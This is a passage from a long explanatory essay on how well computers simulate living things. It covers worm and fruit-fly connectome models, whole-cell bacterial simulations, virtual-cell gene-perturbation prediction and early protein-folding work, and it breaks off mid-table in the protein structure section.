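The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and eats bacteria. It has only 302 neurons, arranged so similarly in every worm that biologists can name each one. Sydney Brenner chose the species for study in the 1960s because it seemed relatively easy to understand, and in 1986 John White, of Brenner's group, published a nearly complete map of its neural connections, called a connectome. Copying an animal depends on data like these, unlike evolving programs in Avida, and few animals have been studied as much as this worm. Yet in 2025 no simulation behaved like the worm in more than a few ways.

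### Forty years of attempts

In the magazine Asterisk, a researcher working on a worm simulation suggests how to judge one. A simulated worm on a simulated dish should behave like a real worm on a real dish. It should react to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would, and its behaviour should stay realistic over time.

Teams in Oregon and Japan planned ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither got far. In 2004 researchers at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that responded when they poked its head but did little else. They knew which neurons were connected but not the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the worm react correctly. Those values may not have resembled the real ones.

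The best-known project, OpenWorm, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Its software combines a simulation of neurons with one of a soft body moving through fluid (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). Volunteers could improve each part separately. But *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project still hadn't brought its tools together in one framework, and that feedback from the body to the nervous system was unsolved.

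David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a rival project called Nemaload. He planned to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and record what happened, using optogenetics, a technique for switching neurons on and off with light. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem remains unsolved.

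The most detailed model so far came from Beijing in December 2024. It divides each neuron into segments and gives the body 96 muscles, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The virtual worm senses a food gradient, its neurons drive its muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. The team adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the neurons' activity matched recordings. The center describes this as a simulation of the whole 302-neuron system, but in the essay *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a worm researcher counts only 136 neurons in it and complains that the worm can only zigzag forward and doesn't learn.

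Other models do some of what this one can't. Kim and colleagues built a model worm with 279 neurons that crawls forward and backward, turns, and avoids things. They did not fit the properties of individual neurons to its behaviour. None of the model's seven modules deals with learning, however. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* models a worm that seeks out salt according to the concentration it remembers, but reduces the worm's body to a point moving at constant speed.

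### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. It doesn't record how strong each synapse is. The worm's connectome also doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron.

Two of the worm's neurons can illustrate why this matters. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, AVA helps to start backward movement and AVB helps to drive forward movement. Suppose that each affects the other, that a touch gives both an input of 10, and that the worm moves in the direction favoured by the more active one. Suppose also that each neuron's activity is 10 plus the other's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, with a negative strength for inhibition. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the kind that a simulation has to do:

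| Strength from AVB to AVA | Strength from AVA to AVB | Activity of AVA | Activity of AVB | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.8 | 9.5 | 2.4 | Backward |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 9.5 | Forward |
| −0.2 | +0.8 | 6.9 | 15.5 | Forward |

The wiring diagram is the same in all three rows, but swapping the connection strengths or changing the sign of one connection reverses the worm's direction. A modeller could adjust the strengths until the worm backed away from a touch, as a real worm might, but many other pairs of strengths would produce the same retreat. With 302 neurons and thousands of connections, far more combinations of incorrect values would produce the right behaviour.

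Neurons also differ in how much charge their membranes store and how much input they need before they respond. Some chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, can drift from one neuron to others it has no synapse with. A connectome shows a single moment, but learning changes both the strengths of synapses and the neurons' own properties. White also pieced his original map together from five worms rather than mapping a single animal.

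These properties are hard to measure because biologists map connections by slicing a dead animal and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. For decades the only accurate way to measure a living neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, and a skilled person could measure about three neurons at once. As of its latest updates, OpenWorm was still adding detailed models of ion currents (the flows of charge through a neuron's membrane) a couple of neurons at a time. Microscopes can now film activity throughout a living worm's brain, using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The article in Asterisk therefore attributes the earlier failures to timing.

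### Predicting how a fly feeds

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used this wiring to build a very simple model, published the same month in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

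Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which was the only number Shiu and colleagues had to choose. They determined whether each connection excites or inhibits from a prediction of which chemical transmitter the neuron sending the signal releases.

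When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, and the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, and used light to do the same in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the other 95, only four did. The model's response to sugar depended on the specific strengths of the connections between neurons. When the researchers shuffled these strengths at random, sugar activated the motor neuron in just one of 100 simulations.

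The fly model's mistakes are informative too. A type of neuron called Usnea matters for feeding in living flies but had no such role in the model. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model therefore probably missed Usnea's role because it leaves out neuropeptides. It also missed the role of a neuron called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so Phantom had no activity to inhibit.

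This is much better evidence about mechanism than a virtual worm that moves in a lifelike way, because the researchers tested predictions about particular cells. But the evidence concerns brief reactions, the model doesn't learn, and Shiu has called it extremely simplified.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. About two weeks later, a University of Washington team posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment meant as a warning, in which a worm's simulated nervous system controls a fly's virtual body. *eLife* published the paper with reviews in August.

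The sphinx has three parts. The first is a network of all 302 worm neurons, connected as in the worm's connectome, with fixed settings. The second is a fly's body in a physics simulator, which sends sensory signals to the worm's neurons. The third is an artificial neural network that translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and changes its settings to earn more reward. The reward was higher when the movements were closer to those of real flies.

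The sphinx learned to walk like a fly, although worms don't have legs. Brunton and colleagues think this happened because the translator did all the learning. The worm network only had to supply activity varied enough for the translator to turn into steps, and they expected a network with random connections to do just as well.

Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to connect its brain model to a body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might produce a walking fly when connected this way. He said nobody can tell whether Eon's model does better because the company hasn't published its methods. Shiu largely agreed, and said that Eon's fly was not a full copy and "digital twin" might be a better name.

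The reviewers agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment. The first reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues hadn't tried the random network they mentioned, and reasonably asked them to run it or to shuffle the worm's connections. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a fly's wiring isn't necessary for realistic walking, but it doesn't show that the wiring makes no difference.

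The second and third reviewers noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically and that flies step rhythmically too. The translator might therefore have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. If so, the model wouldn't be as meaningless as its makers said. The third reviewer suspected that the trick would be harder with behaviour such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised a bad model if it had contained a fly's brain, since the researchers here knew from the start that the brain was wrong.

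The experiment still casts doubt on behavioural fidelity, a simulation's outward likeness to an animal, as evidence of how the simulation works inside. If a virtual fly can walk well with a worm's wiring, walking well is very weak evidence that another virtual fly works like a real one inside. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish imitating an organism from sharing its causes, as Rosen's followers do, and call only the second "emulation". They compare imitation to a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

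The mechanism matters less if the claim is only that computers can replicate adaptive flexibility in principle, and an algorithm that works nothing like a fly's brain did generate a fly's walk. But copying recorded steps isn't adaptive flexibility. A real fly changes its gait when it loses a leg, while a program trained to imitate six-legged walking may fall over. Matching a real animal's behaviour would therefore be stronger evidence if the simulation did so in conditions it hadn't been trained for.

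### Running the connectome untrained

In September 2026 a large consortium published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. According to the MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It was the first to include a fly's brain joined by an intact neck to its nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. Modellers can therefore follow signals from the eyes to the legs.

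People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect had the same weakness as the sphinx. Their makers had trained something flexible on top of the connectome, and the connectome hardly mattered. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one song and couldn't play others.

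Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by not training any link between the brain and the body. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from another connectome, that of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the equations and constants of Shiu and colleagues' model. They also made a rewired version in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners.

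First they tested 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed outright and failed in the rewired network, as expected if the exact wiring matters. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of the synapses onto its target.

Several of the others failed for reasons the researchers could identify. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through a direct electrical link to a motor neuron. The connectome records only chemical synapses, and the jump signal didn't get through until the researchers added the electrical link by hand. Some steering neurons turn a fly by reducing the activity of the legs on one side. In a silent network there was no activity to reduce, and these neurons turned the virtual fly the wrong way. With background activity, one pair turned it the right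 way whether the left or the right neuron was activated.

The researchers then put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total, many of them behind walls. Over 20 runs of each arena, the intact network reached 95% of the sources and the rewired one 18%. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7%. When the researchers replayed the intact fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with its senses disconnected, it reached only 2%. The fly therefore had to respond to what it sensed rather than follow a fixed routine.

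The gap between 95% and 18% is less impressive because Minnick and colleagues wrote the fly's turning rule themselves. The rule compares the odour on the left and right, and the network supplies a number that sets how strongly the fly turns towards or away from the odour. In one arena, a fly without its mushroom body, the part of the brain that produces this number, reached none of the three odour sources. When the researchers set the number by hand to about its usual value, the fly reached all three. So the wiring mattered mainly because it supplied one suitable number, and the researchers accept that they haven't shown that the connectome computes the turn.

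The researchers also simulated learning in the fly. In living flies, punishment weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, and the fly then avoids the odour that came with the punishment. After similar weakening in the simulation, none of 20 flies reached an odour source that all of them had reached before. But they avoided the odour even if they had been punished without it, so their avoidance didn't depend on linking the two. In the model, about two-thirds of the relevant cells fired whether an odour was present or not, while in a living fly only 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. After the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, only flies that had met the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour.

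A trained model can still be informative if researchers check more than its movements. A group at the Janelia Research Campus has linked a nerve-cord connectome to a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles and thousands of touch-sensitive bristles and other sensors. Xu (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, that when the researchers prompted this fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. The sphinx has no fly neurons, so nobody could compare it with a fly in this way.

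### Missing measurements or a limit of principle

The easiest explanation for why the worm has been hard to simulate for so long is that modellers lacked the measurements. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm, and Minnick and colleagues note that the results differ from predictions based on wiring alone. Modellers are now getting the measurements, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that data on structure and function from the same animal are still exceptionally rare. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the failed attempts did not involve a huge effort.

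The fly models support this explanation more directly. Researchers often traced the models' errors to something specific the connectome leaves out, such as an electrical link, a neuropeptide or background activity, and in some cases adding it made the model work. If flies did something beyond computation, we would have no particular reason to expect such fixes to work.

A weakness of these repairs is that a modeller working on a less familiar circuit wouldn't know what to add. Minnick and colleagues knew about the electrical link because biologists had already found it in living flies, and they knew how many cells should respond to an odour. The sphinx's first reviewer argues that nobody knows which quantities to measure or in how much detail, and that adding detail doesn't guarantee a better model. Modellers could also keep blaming failures on a lack of data indefinitely. People have expected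 new instruments to solve the problem before, as Dalrymple's forecast shows.

The other explanation is that, as Jaeger and colleagues argue, every fixed model of an organism has a limit that more measurement can't remove. The results of worm simulations so far are compatible with this view but don't favour it, because no model has yet had the measurements needed for a fair test.

An experiment could start to separate the two explanations. Modellers would build a simulated worm from measurements of one group of animals in ordinary conditions, then test it against different worms in a situation the modellers hadn't seen. Real worms remember what has made them ill, according to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, so one test could compare how quickly real and simulated worms learn to avoid an unfamiliar, harmful bacterium. Even genetically identical worms differ in speed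 and appetite, so the simulation would be good enough if it differed from real worms no more than they differ from one another.

The modellers would then repeat the test as they added measurements of synaptic strengths, neuropeptides and the changes that come with learning. If the errors shrank to the level of the differences between real worms, missing measurements would have caused them, and it would be very hard to maintain that computers can't, even in principle, replicate the worm's flexibility. If the errors stopped shrinking well above that level, and did so again in other tests, critics of computation would have the kind of evidence they now lack, though it wouldn't be conclusive, because the equations might be wrong or an unmeasured molecule might matter.

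The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that a whole-worm model needs several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals. It also argues that tools for mapping, stimulating and recording neurons already work across the worm's whole nervous system. Measuring the chemistry inside each neuron would be harder, because no instrument can follow all the molecules in a living cell.

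## Simulating a single cell

A single cell should be easier to simulate than a worm. The simplest bacteria have about 500 genes and no nervous system, yet they feed, grow, copy their DNA and divide. One way to simulate a cell is to calculate its behaviour from its known chemistry. This has produced working simulations of very simple bacteria, but human cells are still far too complicated for it. Most researchers who model human cells therefore train a program on measurements from millions of cells to predict how a cell will respond, which doesn't require understanding the chemistry behind the response.

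### Building a bacterium from its chemistry

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published arguably the first model to cover nearly every molecule in a cell. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a sexually transmitted bacterium with 525 genes, because it has one of the smallest known genomes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the model has 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, and its code fills nearly 3,000 pages.

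No single kind of mathematics suits everything a cell does, so the team split the cell into 28 processes and modelled each one separately. Copying a gene into RNA involves few molecules and a lot of chance, so they simulated it with random events. For metabolism they used flux balance analysis, which finds reaction rates that use up each substance as fast as they produce it and let the cell grow as fast as possible.

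The processes affect one another through 16 shared variables, as *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* explains. These record, for example, how many copies of each protein there are and where proteins sit on the DNA. In each simulated second, every process starts from the shared values, runs on its own and then updates them. If metabolism produces less energy in one second, less is available for making proteins in the next. A simulated cell took about ten hours to divide, roughly as long as a real one, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*.

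To test the model, Karr and colleagues disabled one gene at a time and checked whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. Its predictions of which genes are essential agreed with laboratory results 79% of the time. Guessing "essential" every time would do almost as well, at about 73%, because 382 of the 525 genes are essential. The comparison is rough, since the model covered only about 400 of the genes. In 2013 Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues studied mutants that grew at different speeds in the simulation and in the laboratory. They used the differences to work out which reaction rates in the model were probably wrong, and new measurements confirmed their corrections.

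The most detailed simulation so far is of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with an artificially reduced genome of 493 genes. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its entire life cycle, including metabolism, the copying and reading of genes, growth and division. Their model gives molecules realistic positions in three dimensions but doesn't track individual atoms. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the simulated cycle averaged within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes.

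The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the team's 50 simulations took 15,000 hours of processing on graphics chips. Each simulation took four to six days on two chips, so it ran 55 to 82 times slower than the real cell.

The close match in timing comes partly from the data used to build the model. Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows, and Yates reports that they repeatedly refined the simulations against experiments. Other numbers came from related species. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up study, uses a copying speed of 100 DNA letters a second, based on measurements in *Mycoplasma capricolum*. Two copying machines travel round the circular chromosome in opposite directions, so at that speed they need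 about 45 minutes to copy its 543,000 letters. In the full model, the speed also depends on how much raw material for DNA the metabolism has produced. However, Thornburg and colleagues' model reproduced several measurements at once, including how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, the cell contains, which would be hard to achieve by adjusting one or two numbers.

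The biggest gap is in knowledge of what the genes do. According to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, about 15% of the proteins in a slightly smaller version of the cell have no known function, although nearly all of them are essential. A modeller can include the production of such a protein but not what the protein does.

Even so, the simulation is good evidence that self-production does not stop a computer from simulating a cell. The simulated cell makes proteins and membrane that it needs to make more of them, on a much larger scale than the STU metabolism, and the program runs without difficulty.

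The simulations are weaker evidence about adaptation. They followed a normal life cycle, and the cell's designers had removed genes it didn't need in a rich laboratory medium. A bacterium in changing conditions would need some of those genes, so the easiest cell to simulate is probably also one of the least adaptable. The cell can still evolve. In 2023 Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues reported that a close variant had lost more than half its fitness when its genome was cut down, and regained it over 2,000 generations. Simulating each generation takes five days, so simulating a single line of descent for 2,000 generations would take 27 years, and simulating natural selection would require a whole population.

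### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Researchers who train "virtual cell" models usually try to predict how switching off one gene changes the activity of all the others, which is a narrower goal than simulating the whole cell.

The training data come from experiments called Perturb-seq. Researchers turn down different genes in different cells, often with CRISPRi, a tool that blocks the cell from reading a chosen gene. They break the cells open and count the RNA copied from each gene, which shows how active the gene was. During training, a model receives data on undisturbed cells and the name of the gene that was turned down, and predicts the activity of the other genes. Researchers leave some of the turned-down genes out of training and use them to test the model.

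To predict the effect of turning down a gene that was never turned down in its training data, a model needs other information about that gene. GEARS, published in 2023, uses a database of what genes are known to do, so it can draw on the effects of genes with similar roles. Researchers first train other models, called foundation models, on data from millions of cells, most of them undisturbed, hoping the models will learn how genes relate to one another.

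*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. One test used human leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the individual genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

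The simplest serious competitor was an additive rule, which assumes that two genes have the same effects together as they have separately. If y stands for the activity of some measured gene, on a logarithmic scale, the prediction for turning up A and B together is:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

The rule subtracts the control value once because both of the other measurements already include it. Here is an example with invented numbers for two measured genes, on a scale where each extra unit means a doubling:

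| Measured gene | Control | A turned up | B turned up | Additive prediction | Actual result for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 + 6 − 6 = 5 | 5 |

A alone doubles the activity of X and B alone quadruples it, so the rule predicts an eightfold increase. The real increase is only fourfold, a shortfall biologists call buffering. The rule is exactly right for Y. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each prediction by squaring the error for each gene, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The additive rule's error here is √(1² + 0²) = 1. A rule that always predicts no change from the control would have an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2.

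The real test scored 1,000 measured genes for each pair. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, even though that rule uses no data on pairs. The models were also no better than the rule that predicts no change at finding pairs of genes that together do something unexpected. They should have had an advantage there, since the additive rule can't predict such effects by definition.

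Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data. Here they used two simple methods. One predicts the average result of all the training experiments, whichever gene is turned down. The other is a linear model that describes each measured gene i with ten numbers, gᵢₖ, and each turned-down gene j with another ten, pⱼₗ:

predicted activity = bᵢ + Σₖ Σₗ gᵢₖ wₖₗ pⱼₗ

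Here bᵢ is the average activity of gene i in the training experiments. The only other unknown is a table of 100 weights, wₖₗ, which a computer can calculate directly. No deep-learning model consistently beat either method.

Earlier successes had depended partly on weaker comparisons. For single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compares GEARS with an older deep-learning model, a rule that predicts no change, and a method that spreads effects through a network of genes. GEARS beat all three, but these tests didn't include the average.

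These results show that the deep-learning models had learned very little about how genes work together, despite their size. The methods that outperformed them were also algorithms, so the results don't show that cells are beyond computation. The tests covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and the models have improved since.

### Better metrics, more data and newer models

One reply is that the tests measured the wrong thing. Cells often react in similar ways, such as growing more slowly, when any of many important genes is turned down. A method that predicts only this shared reaction can score well without any information about the particular gene. *Systema*, a testing framework published in 2025, is designed to separate the shared reaction from the specific one. The study that introduced it found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across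 ten datasets, so its criticism of the usual scores is not a defence of those models. Other researchers have since found measures on which foundation models do better. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

Scores can also make a model look better than it is. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held the first Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. One of the challenge's three scores was meant to reward predictions that distinguished one gene's effects from another's, but teams could raise it by exaggerating every predicted change. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline on another score, the average error per gene. The winning team combined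 deep learning with ordinary statistics because it had found that AI alone didn't reliably beat the statistics.

The 2026 challenge was harder. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines, and had data only on undisturbed cells from those lines. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that scientists often need predictions for cells they can't experiment on, such as rare cells or diseased cells that change when they grow outside the body.

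According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, the leading teams started from experiments in which other researchers had turned down the same genes in other kinds of cell, then adjusted the results. Of the 300 genes, 298 already appeared in data from two widely used cell lines. Even the third-placed team, which had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's predictions with data from these older experiments.

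The models predicted what cells have in common better than what makes each type different. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten leading models in an earlier round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They also tended to predict too many effects. In that round, turning down a gene typically caused clear changes in 22 to 44 others, but the eventual winner's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said the models still add little to what a biologist could learn by looking up a real measurement in another cell line.

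More data is the most popular remedy, and some evidence supports it. In the single-gene tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model first trained on experiments on another cell line consistently did best. Training on undisturbed cells helped much less. Illumina (2026), the sequencing company that won the second challenge by a wide margin, credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of altering genes in over 200 cell lines. But two independent researchers came second using only public data, which they carefully cleaned and combined from 128 studies.

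Newer models have also started to beat the averages. On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners released CellGemma, a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average response and trained the model on what remained, so it couldn't do well by learning only the shared reaction. They compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests on drugs, genes or patients that were missing from the training data. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so they measured success as a share of the best score the data allow. CellGemma reached 49%, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model that covered a similar range of tests.

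Wang and colleagues then used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. It ranked 15,000 compounds. In the laboratory, some of those it ranked highly increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, though the effects varied between cell lines. This is better evidence than another high score, because none of these experiments had been in the model's training data.

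The 2025 result therefore no longer holds for deep learning in general. However, simple methods remain competitive on some tasks. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports this on four datasets. CellGemma also still misses about half of what a perfect model could predict.

### Why a cell's next move is hard to predict

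Adaptation makes these predictions difficult because the same change can have different effects on different types of cell. In the final round of the 2026 challenge, turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 102 others in a brain-tumour line, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines. The models did noticeably worse on the brain-tumour cells.

A cell's behavior also depends on its history, even when its genes and surroundings are the same. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner grew *E. coli* with a chemical that resembles lactose and switches on the bacteria's lactose-digesting genes. At a certain low concentration, bacteria that already had these genes on kept them on for many generations, while the genes stayed off in the other bacteria. One of these genes encodes a transporter that brings in more of the chemical, so the genes stay on in a cell that already has many transporters.

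The cell's past doesn't prevent simulation in principle, because it affects the cell only through its present state, here mainly the number of transporters. An equation with two stable states can describe both outcomes. But to simulate a particular cell, a modeller has to know which state it is in, and measuring that usually kills the cell.

Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, argues that this is the main reason why biology is hard for AI. Alex Plesa, who has built predictive models of ageing in human cells, takes a neutrophil chasing bacteria as the example. To predict its next turn, a researcher would want measurements that are fast enough to keep up, leave the cell alive, and cover many kinds of molecule. No existing instrument offers all three:

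- Researchers can make proteins glow and film them in a living cell. This is fast, but they can follow only three or four proteins before the colours become hard to tell apart.
- RNA sequencing measures thousands of genes at once but destroys the cell. RNA levels also change over hours, whereas the neutrophil changes direction in seconds.

Biologists can kill and measure a new batch of cells every hour and put the results in order, but each measurement comes from different cells. If half of a group of neutrophils go left around an obstacle and half go right, their average path runs straight through the obstacle, where no cell went. A model trained on such averages could have a small error and still be useless for steering a particular cell. The challenge's organisers faced a similar problem, because a 20% fall in a gene's average activity could mean a small fall in every cell or a large fall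 in a few.

A newer method avoids killing the cell but still fits Plesa's argument. In 2022, Wanze Chen and colleagues in Switzerland used a tiny probe to draw some fluid out of living immune cells, sequenced the RNA in it, and watched how the same cells responded to a bacterial toxin. The activity of one gene before the exposure helped explain why some cells reacted more strongly than others. The method measures a living cell broadly, but it is slow and works on only a few cells at a time.

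Plesa's title goes too far, since more data of the existing kind has clearly helped. Funders also seem to accept part of the argument. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that several organisations had committed $1.8 billion, including $400 million for new technology to measure and alter cells. Some of the $400 million will go to microscopes that can image huge numbers of cells in living tissue, and some to electron microscopy that shows nearly atomic detail, but only in frozen cells.

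Plesa models a better instrument on the voltage clamp, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to study nerve cells. The clamp continuously measures the voltage across a living cell's membrane and supplies just enough current to keep that voltage constant. The current shows how much charge is passing through the membrane's channels. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley used such measurements to work out equations that still predict nerve impulses. But they had to control only one variable, and a neutrophil's behaviour depends on far more.

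Plesa calls this the only predictive model of a cell process with the precision of physics. That seems too pessimistic, and one of the exceptions concerns adaptation. *E. coli* swims in a straight line and now and then tumbles to change direction. If the amount of food suddenly rises, it tumbles less for a while, then returns to its usual rate even though the extra food is still there, which leaves it ready to detect the next change. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler simulated the proteins involved and predicted that large changes in the amounts of those proteins would affect how long the bacterium took to recover, but that it would still return almost exactly to its earlier rate. Two years later Uri Alon and colleagues altered the amounts in living bacteria and confirmed both predictions.

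A modeller reproducing this adaptation therefore doesn't need to measure those proteins exactly. Evolution may favour such tolerance, since the number of copies of a protein varies from cell to cell. But this response involves only a handful of proteins, and nobody knows how many of a human cell's responses are equally tolerant.

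## Predicting protein structure

Computers predict the shape of a single protein far better than they predict the behaviour of a whole cell. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, typically a few hundred long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines which molecules the protein can hold, cut or join. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene. Finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years.

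Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded without help from a cell. The order of the amino acids evidently determined the shape, so a program ought to be able to predict the shape from that order. In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) explained why nobody could do this by trying every shape. He considered a protein of 150 amino acids, whose shape depends on 450 angles, including 300 rotations along the chain. He estimated that it had 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, which corresponds to ten settings for each of the 300 rotations. A computer that had tested a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. Proteins fold in a few seconds, and Levinthal thought they could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

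He concluded that proteins fold without searching, because short stretches of the chain quickly form stable structures that guide how the rest folds. The huge number of possible shapes therefore rules out only a blind search, just as the number of possible proofs didn't stop a program from proving the local smoothing conjecture.

A computer can simulate the physical process by which a protein folds, but this takes a great deal of computing. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to calculate the forces between the atoms of 12 small proteins, and the simulated chains folded into the right shapes by themselves. The largest had only 80 amino acids. The method is impractical for bigger proteins because, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the simulations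 need too much computing and the physical models are not accurate enough.

### What related proteins reveal

An easier way to get information about a protein's shape is to compare the versions found in related species, which usually keep almost the same shape even after many of their amino acids have changed. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits against a negatively charged one, and their attraction holds two parts of the chain together. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other and the protein may become unstable. A second mutation that makes the other one positive restores the attraction. Surviving lineages therefore tend to have one positive and one negative amino acid at these positions.

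Here is an invented protein of eight amino acids in four species. K has a positive charge, E has a negative one, and the other letters have none. To find positions that change together, give K and S the value 1 and E and T the value −1. Then multiply the values at two positions in each species and add up the results:

| Species | Sequence | Position 2 × position 7 | Position 2 × position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
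| A | MKLSGVEA | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| B | MKLTGVEA | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 × −1 = −1 |
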